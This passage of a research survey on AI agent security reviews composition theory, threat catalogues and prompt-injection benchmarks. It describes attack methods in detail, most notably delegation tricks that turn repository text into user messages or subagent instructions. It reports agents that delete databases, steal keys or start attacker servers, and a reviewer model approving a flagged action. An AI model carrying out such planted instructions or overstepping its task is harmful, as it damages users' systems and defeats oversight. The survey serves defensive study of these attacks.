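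A company might have a research agent that reads the web (A) and sends out findings (C), and a finance agent that reads the accounts (B) and emails suppliers (C). If the finance agent accepts findings from the research agent, a web page can influence what happens to the accounts, even though each agent passes when a designer checks it separately.

In theory, the company could again solve the problem by counting messages from the research agent as untrustworthy input, since the finance agent would then have all three properties. But it would have to do the same for every route between its agents. McKerchar distinguishes direct messages, which a company can inspect as they pass, from shared databases and memory, where an injection can reach any agent that reads them.

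*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that watches such routes from outside. It records each sensitive value and its source when the value first appears. If that value later turns up in another agent's message, the system can trace it back to its source and apply a rule about where it may go. This works only where someone has installed monitoring, and a paraphrased secret might be harder to catch than a copied one.

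### Why checking each agent separately is not enough

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes the two-agent problem. A capability is anything the system can do, and a rule has the form "if all the capabilities in set S are present, those in set T become available". The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything available after the system starts with A and applies the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

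The smallest counterexample has capabilities u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and one rule under which u₁ and u₂ together produce f:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

An ordinary graph of capabilities would not show this. In such a graph, an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough for v. Two agents together can then reach only what one or the other could reach alone, so two safe agents always count as a safe pair. The 24 paths in the earlier example avoid the problem because each path already combines a source, a secret and an outlet. In Spera's terms, the trifecta is a rule with three conditions. The research agent meets two of them, the finance agent meets two, and together they meet all three.

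Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combined capabilities for decades. The paper applies the mathematics to agents and provides methods for auditing them, which are the subject of a provisional patent. Of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such steps are common in ordinary work, but the figure does not measure how many are dangerous.

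Calculating the closure is fast, even for a large system. Writing the rules is harder, because the calculation finds only the forbidden results that someone has thought to describe. Capabilities in this model also never run out once the system has them, so the model has no natural way to represent the refund that an agent issues twice. The companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), contradicts itself in a worked example. It describes a telephone company whose billing and payment agents are safe alone but unsafe together, then states that every pair of agents is safe.

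*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no general method can verify the safety of a whole system, which a company might try to do when separate checks are not enough. The proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the harmless program never finishes, and no algorithm can determine this for every program (the halting problem). If the agent's context, values and running time are all limited, the question can always be answered, but it is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving such problems.

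These results concern methods that must work for every possible agent and catch every program that behaves like the dangerous one. A designer can still give up some useful behaviour to get a simpler guarantee. For example, a company that disconnects an agent from the network does not need to predict which messages the agent would have sent.

### Noninterference and what it says about agents

In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists studied a similar problem in computers shared by users with access to secrets ("high" users) and users without it ("low" users). A system has noninterference if nothing the high users do affects what the low users see. Researchers asked whether two systems with this property would keep it when connected. McCullough examined this question in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

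Whether secure components stay secure when connected depends on the exact security property and on how they are connected. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares several versions of the property. One version, noninference, holds if you can take any run the system could produce, blank out everything high-clearance users put in or received, and always get another run the system could produce. A low-clearance user can then never be sure that any high-clearance user was active.

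McLean then considers three ways to connect two systems. In a product, they sit side by side without communicating. In a cascade, the output of one becomes the input of the other. In a feedback connection, the second system also sends its output back to the first. If both systems have one of the four properties he examines, their product or cascade has it too. Feedback always preserves only noninference and a stricter property called separability. It may or may not preserve the other two, depending on the systems.

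Feedback causes problems because some of these properties require only that a suitable run exists. If a high user's input changes, there must be some run in which the low users see the same thing, but the high-level output in that run may differ. With feedback, that output becomes the other system's input, which changes what comes back, and so on. Each system can satisfy its own property at every step even if no single run satisfies both properties.

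Secure components need not form a secure system, but some security properties can survive composition. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes restrictiveness, a property that survives when systems are hooked together. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback. Mantel (2002) showed that some security properties can even emerge only once components are combined.

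The warning about feedback applies to agents because tool results return to the model that requested them, and agents in a group send messages back and forth. McLean's advice to avoid feedback wherever possible would rule out most agents, but a designer could follow part of it, for example by letting a research agent send findings to a finance agent without receiving anything in return.

The theorems apply less well to AI agents. They assume components with an exact, proven property, and nobody has proved such a property for an agent whose model reads secrets and strangers' mail in one stream. The theorems therefore cannot show whether two particular agents will leak data. They also cover which runs are possible but not how likely those runs are, so a system could pass the noninference test and still let a low user guess a secret correctly most of the time.

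Strict noninterference would also forbid much of what people want from agents. If it were reversed to protect an assistant from outside influence, a stranger's email could not affect anything the assistant does, so the assistant could not summarize it. Agents need rules about which kinds of influence to allow, and the older theory helps little in choosing them.

### Why layered checks can disappoint

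Designers who cannot remove a property often add several checks instead, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose the office assistant has a filter on incoming text, a second model that reviews its plans, and a requirement that the employee approve each message. Each check stops 90% of attacks when tested alone.

If the checks fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If they all fail on the same attacks, the reviewing model and the employee add nothing to the filter, and 10% get through, a hundred times as many, although each check has the same miss rate as before. Real systems probably fall somewhere between. For example, if the reviewing model misses half of the attacks the filter missed, and the employee approves 80% of those that both missed, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%.

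These safeguards are likely to share failures. The filter and the reviewing model may have learned from similar examples, so wording that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. The employee may see only a description that the assistant wrote after reading the attacker's text, in which case her approval depends on the model that has already failed.

The attacker also chooses which attacks to send. An article in *The Economist* recommended building AI systems the way Victorian engineers built bridges, with enough redundancy to allow for unreliable iron. Willison rejects the comparison for security, where he considers 99% a failing grade because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Even at the 0.1% success rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

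The original 90% may also be too high. Willison describes a 2025 study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. If each of the assistant's three checks stopped only 10% of such attacks, about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would get through, even if the checks failed independently.

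Layers of defense are more useful when they depend on different things. A filter checks the wording of an email, while a network rule blocks unknown addresses regardless of wording. An attacker who finds a phrase that gets past the filter still has to find an address that the network rule allows.

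## What threat catalogues and literature reviews show about overlap

Threat catalogues and literature reviews mostly support the idea that a few failures lie behind many threats to agents, because the same mechanisms keep appearing in them under different headings. However, they are evidence of what experts think recurs, and many of these experts read and review one another's work, so their views are not fully independent.

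### How OWASP, Microsoft and MITRE divide the field

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer taxonomy that accompanies the agentic Top 10, identifies threats from the design of a typical agent, including its model, tools and stored memory. OWASP chose not to follow an established threat modelling method, partly because such methods can put newcomers off. It also left out threats that its other guides cover, so whether a threat gets its own heading can depend on what else the publisher has written. For example, the taxonomy adds no new threat for supply chains, which already had an entry in OWASP's list for language model applications. The agentic Top 10, published the same month, does have a supply chain category.

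The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, from April 2025, was mostly a forecast. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* explains that the company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, based it on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling and its own early experience. That version separated failures that are new with agents, such as agent impersonation, from older failures that agents make worse, such as memory poisoning. Version 2.0, from June 2026, adds the results of a year of attacks on deployed agents. Microsoft reports that these results falsified some of its predictions, but does not say which ones in its announcement.

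MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has a catalogue called ATLAS that describes attacks on systems that use AI from the attacker's side. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), ATLAS lists tactics and techniques and is modelled on MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting a foothold or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

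Suppose a supplier's email leads the office assistant to save a false bank account number in its notes. OWASP's list has a heading for memory, the part the attacker corrupted. The first version of Microsoft's catalogue would class the case as an old failure that agents make worse. ATLAS would split it into techniques according to the attacker's aim at each step. All three descriptions are correct, but counting the headings from any one of them would reveal little about how many separate things went wrong.

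This disagreement extends well beyond three catalogues. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injection. It found that OWASP, ATLAS and the US standards institute NIST each divide the field differently and share little beyond the distinction between direct injection, where the user is the attacker, and indirect injection. More than twenty public collections of attacks also use incompatible labels.

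The catalogues' compilers are not independent of one another, however. Two leaders of Microsoft's red team sat on the expert review board for the OWASP list, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's. OWASP's taxonomy refers readers to ATLAS for more general threats. When all three catalogues include a threat, their agreement is closer to one community's shared opinion than to three separate findings.

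### Where the headings overlap

Microsoft's version 2.0 added seven categories:

1. Agentic supply chain compromise: a third-party plugin, prompt template or tool definition contains instructions in ordinary language that change what the agent does. The attacker doesn't have to alter any program code.
2. Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal, without the attacker taking full control of the agent.
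3. Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or greater permissions than it has, and the agent coordinating the work does not check.
4. Computer use agent visual attack: something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for an agent that operates a graphical interface.
5. Session context contamination: an attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later steps, and no single step sets off a safeguard.
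6. MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for example through a poisoned tool description or a server that overrides the instructions of other servers.
7. Capability and architecture disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, the structure of its standing instructions or the rules for when it asks a person for approval, which helps an attacker plan.

A tool description with hidden instructions fits both the first category and the sixth. Microsoft separates goal hijacking from agent compromise, a category in the first version of its taxonomy, because how an attacker gets in differs from what the attacker wants, so one attack can belong to both. Microsoft also compares inter-agent trust escalation to the confused deputy and notes that capability disclosure can result from indirect prompt injection, which the taxonomy already covered. The additions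 describe real differences between attacks, but several are new ways to cause older failures.

In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 50 papers and identify nine recurring classes of failure: indirect prompt injection, instruction confusion, tool misuse, memory poisoning, supply-chain compromise, privilege escalation and sandbox escape, side-effect amplification, multi-agent delegation abuse, and governance failure. They write that these classes are not mutually exclusive. In their example, a compromised add-on enables an indirect prompt injection, which leads to privilege escalation, so a single incident belongs to three classes.

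Five of the nine classes correspond closely to patterns in this report. Two are indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning. Chen and colleagues describe a third, tool misuse, as a confused deputy problem. Side-effect amplification, in which harmless actions build up into a harmful chain, is a form of unsafe composition. Delegation abuse, in which one agent manipulates another, often relies on transitive trust. Governance failure matches none of the seven patterns because it concerns how an organisation responds, for example by failing to withdraw an agent's permissions. The nine classes do not include approval mismatch or provenance loss.

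Baek and colleagues sort the threats from their 66 studies into 32 families, some of which share evidence. The same three sources on tools that return hostile results appear in both the family for attacks through tool execution and the family for manipulated tool descriptions and responses. Two studies of contaminated shared memory likewise support one family about persistent state and another about threats spreading between agents. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the families are separate phenomena, so the count mainly reflects how finely they divided the literature.

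Damianakis and Psounis come closest to testing whether attacks listed under different headings are the same. They classify injected text only by how the attacker constructed it, not by where it arrives or what the attacker wants the model to do. Their six mechanisms are manipulating the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspection would detect it, the reason to comply, the situation presented to the model, and the form of the answer. They gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public collections and labelled several thousand with the help of a language model, whose labels people checked. Most attacks combined several techniques, and the techniques came from only a few of the six mechanisms.

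On this view, a poisoned tool description, a poisoned memory and a hostile message from another agent are new channels for familiar kinds of text. This supports the idea that one failure recurs under many headings, but only for injection. The classification does not cover what the agent was permitted to do, and it presents the coverage of its six mechanisms as a hypothesis that others can test. The channel still matters to a defender, because the employee who deletes a hostile email also has to find the note it left behind.

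Provenance loss is the hardest pattern to find in these lists. None of Baek and colleagues' 32 families is named for it, but it appears in their definition of a security property called interaction and trust integrity, which requires an agent to interpret information according to its source and authority. A likely reason is that the lists mostly cover what attackers do, whereas a harness can lose the record of who wrote something while making a routine summary. Nguyen and colleagues, however, do have a category for identity and provenance.

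### Recording a threat along four dimensions

Baek and colleagues describe each threat with four sets of labels, which they write as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, to avoid choosing a single way to sort threats.

- S, the affected surface, is the part of the system that goes wrong, such as the agent's reasoning or its memory.
- B, the boundary, is where hostile information or authority enters or spreads, such as between an agent and a tool.
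- P, the property, is the security goal that the attack violates, such as confidentiality.
- A, the architecture, is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the attack.

One of their rows describes an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks such as handling email and bank transactions in a simulated environment. The attacker puts instructions in the data that a tool returns, and these redirect the agent to a different task. The row reads:

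- S = reasoning and planning; action and tools
- B = agent to tool
- P = goal integrity; action and authorisation integrity
- A = single agent.

In this report's terms, the attack combines indirect prompt injection with a confused deputy. The agent adopts a goal its user never gave it (a violation of goal integrity) and uses its tools without proper authority (a violation of authorisation integrity). In a catalogue with one heading per threat, the attack could be listed under only one of the two.

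The separate labels also distinguish attacks that look alike. Two other rows involve the boundary between agents. In one, an attacker intercepts messages in a chain of three agents and changes the group's answers to test questions, which violates the integrity of the agents' goals and communication. In the other, one agent extracts made-up personal data that only another agent had, which violates confidentiality. A defence that stopped messages from being altered in transit would help with the first attack but not the second, because the hostile agent in the second asks its questions openly.

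Baek and colleagues group 15 families as functional threats, meaning threats that affect a component of the agent. Ten of these families list more than one boundary, so the same part of an agent can fail because of something a user typed, a web page or a tool's output. But each row summarises a whole family, and its labels need not have occurred together in any one experiment.

The labels do not record order or cause either. Suppose a stranger's email leads the office assistant to save a false note, which later causes a wrong payment request. In another case, the email leads directly to the wrong payment request, and the assistant then saves a false note about it. Both cases involve memory, tools and the mailbox, so their labels could be identical. Preventing the assistant from writing notes would stop the payment request only in the first case. Showing that failures form a chain requires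 a record of the steps or an experiment that removes one of them.

### Which threats researchers have tested

Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies with public code or data. Of these, 16 attacked single agents and six attacked groups of agents. Seven of the 22 also tested a defence. They also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of which test single agents. Ten of the 11 benchmarks are associated with studies among the 22, so the two counts largely cover the same work.

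Most of this evidence concerns attacks through prompts, memory and tools. There is less testing of human oversight, governance failures, and attacks that persist across sessions. The gaps are larger when the studies are compared with the seven patterns. Only one of the 22 studies, the benchmark AgentLAB, lists tool chaining among its attacks. It also separates planting a false memory from using it later, which a test of state poisoning needs to do. None of the 22 lists misleading a human approver among the threats it demonstrated, although bypassing human approval was the weakness that Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently.

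These gaps partly reflect how Baek and colleagues chose their studies. They excluded attacks whose authors released no materials, which would rule out much of the testing that companies do privately. They also warn that their counts do not show what the whole field has neglected. Approval may also get less attention because a realistic test needs human participants, while a prompt injection test does not.

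*Clawed and Dangerous* found a similar imbalance in a different selection of papers. Its 50 papers include 11 on attacks, 12 on defences and 10 on benchmarks, but only three audits and two papers on operating agents. Chen and colleagues consider research on persistent memory and on withdrawing an agent's permissions weak. Only 10 of the 50 papers had appeared at peer-reviewed venues, and the review treats a claim from a single preprint as provisional. Both reviews involve researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, so they are not fully independent.

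Even for well-tested threats, results from different studies are hard to combine because the studies measure success differently. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the agent completes the attacker's task in the simulated environment. The study of intercepted messages counts changed answers, and the study of personal data counts the details recovered. Baek and colleagues recommend distinguishing three levels of success: the attack changes the model's response, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action, or it causes a verified unauthorised change in the outside system. Only the third level shows that an attack chain reached its end.

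The arrangement of agents also affects their security. In one study, agents that passed messages along a chain were particularly vulnerable to interception, while in another, chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less personal data. Baek and colleagues see no contradiction, because the attackers had different kinds of control and the studies measured different properties. The two results do not show whether chains are safe in general.

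Benchmarks can also miss part of a threat that they appear to cover. Damianakis and Psounis found that common benchmarks leave some ways of constructing an injection untested. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition, attackers who could adapt their attempts favoured the mechanisms that these benchmarks under-represent. A good score against prompt injection may therefore depend on which injections the test includes.

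### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 risks

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well existing security frameworks cover multi-agent systems. They wrote the study for Crew Scaler, a small organisation, in response to a request for information from NIST. They first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of these systems, then used a generative AI model to identify possible threats to each component and connection in the description. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats.

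A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the first review of the candidate risks, and those found to be redundant, wrong or outside the study's scope were revised or removed. The final list has 193 main risks in nine categories, including memory poisoning, data leakage and trust exploitation. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against every risk on a three-point scale.

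OWASP's work on agent security had the highest coverage overall, at 65.3%, and for the design phase. A generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had the highest coverage for development and operation. Across all 16 frameworks, the lowest average scores were 1.231 for non-determinism (an agent may behave differently each time it runs) and 1.340 for data leakage. Five risks received no coverage from any framework.

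The headline figure of 65.3% needs careful reading because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. If both figures measured the same thing, a framework that covered 65.3% of all the risks would have to cover a majority of at least one category. The two statements could both be true if scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum score. The average score would then be 1.96, just under the study's expected minimum of 2. But on that scale, a framework that ignored every risk would still score 33%.

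To prevent repetition in the list of risks, Nguyen and colleagues required the AI model to explain why each threat differed from known risks to single systems. This requirement also encourages output that presents a familiar failure as new, and the final list does contain near-duplicates. Two entries under "agent-tool coupling" describe suggestions that run tools without showing the user which ones. Several others describe approval screens or summaries that hide a sequence of tool calls. A framework with good advice on showing users what an agent is about to do could earn credit for each of these entries separately.

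These entries also show that a pattern can be easy to miss from the category names alone. The first six risks under agent-tool coupling all concern what a person can see or understand about the agent's actions, and most of them could lead to an approval mismatch, but none of the nine category names refers to approval.

Nguyen and colleagues planned a separate literature search for each of the roughly 1,700 candidates but had not finished when they published. They plan to distinguish between threats that attackers already use, threats supported only by a theoretical argument or a demonstration, and threats that may emerge later. A threat's inclusion among the 193 therefore does not mean that anyone has carried it out. The study is useful as a broad list of possible threats and a rough comparison of what frameworks discuss, but it does not measure whether companies that follow OWASP's advice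 suffer fewer successful attacks than those that follow another framework.

### The seven patterns under OWASP's ten categories

OWASP's taxonomy describes some of the seven patterns in its text even though the Top 10 has no headings for them. It discusses the confused deputy by name and warns that an agent can chain tools in ways that get around each tool's limits.

The table below shows this report's own interpretation of OWASP's ten categories. A mark means that the pattern can directly cause the category's threat.

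| OWASP category | Indirect prompt injection | Confused deputy | Provenance loss | State poisoning | Transitive trust | Unsafe composition | Approval mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | ● | ● | | | | ● | |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | | ● | | | ● | | |
| ASI04 Supply chain | ● | | | | ● | | |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | ● | ● | | | | | ● |
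| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | ● | | ● | ● | | | |
| ASI07 Inter-agent communication | | | ● | | ● | | |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust | | | ● | | | | ● |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | | | | ● | | | |

Every pattern appears under at least two categories. This is not independent evidence of overlap, because the same judgement produced both the patterns and the marks, and another reader might place several marks differently. The table is more useful for finding defences a team might be missing when it works through OWASP's list.

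The three marks in the row for memory and context poisoning can describe successive steps, as in the supplier bank account fraud. But the first step, the injected instruction, is optional. The supplier's email could state a false account number, and the assistant could save it as a fact without following any hidden instruction. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this version of the fraud, but a record of who supplied the number could still help.

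The supply chain row has marks for injection and transitive trust because a third-party tool can carry hostile instructions in its description, and users often accept a tool on someone else's recommendation. Sotiropoulos and colleagues' example for this category, an attack through GitHub's MCP server, does not fit the row neatly. The server did not have to be hostile, because the theft relied on an unsafe composition of permitted actions. A team that took the heading literally might check the origin of every tool it installs and still be open to the same attack.

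The rogue agents category has a single mark, for cases where poisoned memory or settings keep an agent working for an attacker. It also includes agents that drift from their purpose without outside influence. None of the seven patterns explains why an agent would drift, although limiting its permissions could still reduce the damage.

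## Experiments on outside content, privileges and tool sequences

Researchers test whether an agent will act on a stranger's instructions by giving it an ordinary task, planting hostile text in something it will read, and recording what it does. Such a test can isolate one failure, but the attack's success rate depends on how the researchers set up the test.

### What a test fixes

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers fixed four things:

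- Task: each of 41 scenarios starts partway through a conversation written in advance, in which a user has asked for something like a summary of urgent emails.
- Tools: the agent calls tools, works in a code repository or operates a screen. Many of the tool results are simulated.
- Attacker's access: the participant controls one piece of text, such as the body of an email, and can see the earlier conversation and the exact action to trigger.
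- Success rule: in most scenarios, the agent must take the harmful action and its final reply must not reveal this to the user.

Real attackers would usually have to guess what the user had asked and which tools the agent had, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks within one turn.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend on the success rule, which required both the harmful action and a final reply that met certain requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the reply requirements. Participants could try an attack and submit it for judging only if it looked promising, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

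The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 varied between tests of the same model. Dziemian and colleagues measured it in the competition and again by replaying attacks that had beaten at least one model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on a separate Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Rate |
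|---|---|---|
| Competition | Successes among all attempts | 0.5% |
| Replay of 2,679 successful attacks | Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 when replayed | 2.5% |
| Separate benchmark, 1 attempt | Successes | 4.7% |
| Separate benchmark, 10 attempts | At least one success | 33.6% |
| Separate benchmark, 100 attempts | At least one success | 63% |

If each attempt on the separate benchmark independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some targets resist nearly every attack while others fail after a few attempts. The single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to calculate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

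AI companies also choose different measures. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of agent use and included repeated attempts. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) cites Anthropic figures for a newer Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. The two rates measure different things, and TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a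 breach in a working product.

### INFUSE and the newest models

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent large test, ran 19 models through 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a server, with 56 kinds of attack planted in file names, file contents, settings, terminal output and archives. Its agents work from one command line in an isolated container, whereas AgentDojo (2024) gave agents a separate set of tools for each service, so agents in INFUSE can read, change and send files however they choose.

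The test produced 26,220 attacked runs without added defences. A language model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions in each run. Separately, a program checked for evidence that the attack had succeeded, such as altered credentials or a request to the attacker's server. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Success according to the judge | Success according to the program |
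|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Average of all 19 models | 19.6% | 15.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest attack success rate according to the judge, but Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance, because a spending cap cut its runs short. The judge also agreed only moderately with human reviewers (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and tended to miss successful attacks.

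GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the task and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of its attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have had no reason to suspect an attack.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1.0% of any model's runs. An attack can also fail because the model ignored the attacker's instruction, lacked the skill to carry it out, or ran out of turns, so a low attack success rate may reflect limited ability as well as security. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, completed only 17.5% of its tasks even without an attack.

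More capable models were not reliably safer. In INFUSE, the correlation between attack success and scores on a general knowledge test was weak (r = −0.28). Dziemian and colleagues found a similar correlation with scores on a science test (r = −0.31), but it was not statistically significant. They concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

An attack's success also depends on the harness. INFUSE used a simple research harness, and Nguyen, Guo and colleagues replayed 456 of its successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Part of this drop may be chance, because Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated against the same model. Even so, the success rate in a research harness is a poor estimate of the rate in a commercial one.

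INFUSE does not include the newest models from the leading companies. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports the following results:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate is 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios in a separate test of agents that operate a web browser.

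These are large improvements, but Anthropic is reporting on its own models. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, says Anthropic also helped develop the benchmark, with Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. OpenAI says its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the tests above included GPT-6 Astra.

### When a harness promotes hostile text

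Most injection tests leave hostile text where the agent found it, in a file or a tool result. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the harness moves that text into a more trusted role, a form of provenance loss. The paper ranks text in three levels, with tool results at the bottom, user messages in the middle and standing instructions at the top. An escalation occurs when text appears at a higher level than the one where it entered the agent.

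In the experiment, a user asks a coding agent to set up a harmless to-do application from a repository that an attacker controls. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the model, the harness or its permissions. The repository contains a malicious program in plain, readable code, so a model that inspects the code can identify what it does. The 13 attack objectives include stealing a password-like key, sending a phishing email, deleting a database, stopping a security monitor and opening the computer to remote control.

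*When Context Gets Root* first tests three older attacks that leave the text at the tool level. One presents running the malicious program as a required security check, another imitates the model's own reasoning, and the third imitates the formatting of a user message. With ten attempts per method, at least one of these attacks worked for only 9 of the 78 combinations of harness and objective, and the models often recognised the imitations.

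The security check attack follows the design of a benchmark called MCPTox. *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks, reports that such attacks in MCPTox succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's older o1-mini. The setting was different, but the contrast suggests that newer models resist this kind of text much better when it keeps its original label.

**From tool result to user message.** In the main experiment, text in the repository encourages the agent to hand the setup steps to a subagent, a second agent that works on part of the task. The harness passes these steps to the subagent as a user message, and the subagent runs the malicious program. This attack achieved all 13 objectives on all six harnesses, and did so again with automatic review on the three that offer it. In automatic review, another model decides whether each proposed action may go ahead.

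| Harness and model | Objectives reached without escalation | Objectives reached with escalation | Success per attempt | Success after escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 | 31.7% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 13 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 13 | 61.7% | 100% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 13 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
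| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 13 | 72.5% | 96.2% |
| Claude Code with review | 0 | 13 | 37.1% | 86.7% |
| Codex with review | 0 | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen Code with review | 0 | 13 | 59.1% | 100% |

The study's headline figure, a mean success rate of 97.3%, is the average of the last column. It covers only attempts in which the agent had already delegated the task and the harness had presented it as the user's message. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is

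P(success) = P(escalation) × P(success after escalation).

For Claude Code without review, the reported averages imply 41 attempts. Of these, 13 led to escalation and all 13 succeeded, so the success rate is 100% after escalation but 31.7% (13/41) per attempt. Across all nine rows, the success rate per attempt averages about 65%. An objective counts as reached if one of up to ten attempts succeeds, so "13 of 13" does not mean that the attack worked every time.

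Claude Code usually declined to delegate the task, but the high rate after escalation shows that when it did delegate, little prevented the subagent from carrying the task out. In one run, the subagent deleted the application's database and only then warned the user and asked whether the deletion was intended.

The reviewing model had the same problem as the subagent. In one case, Codex's reviewer correctly classified the attacker's server as high risk but let it start because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The approval had come from the repository. This resembles an approval mismatch, except that no person had approved anything.

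The comparison with the older attacks does not fully isolate the effect of the role label, because the attacks also differ in wording. He and colleagues come closer with two runs in which GPT-5.5 received the same request to start a dangerous server. The main agent read the request in the repository, inspected the server and refused, while a subagent that received the request as a user message started the server. But the subagent also had a fresh context and did not inspect the server, so the label may have worked partly by making the model less careful.

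**From tool result to standing instructions.** A more persistent attack has two stages. First, the attacker uses the same delegation trick to replace the harness's usual subagent with a malicious one. Later, when the user asks to start the application, the main agent passes the work to the malicious subagent, whose standing instructions are to alter the application's code.

When the attacker's instructions openly described the harm, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, and in none that used Claude Code. It succeeded in all 117 when the instructions only told the subagent to call a separate script containing the malicious code. The instructions also limited the number of steps, which discouraged the model from opening the script to check it.

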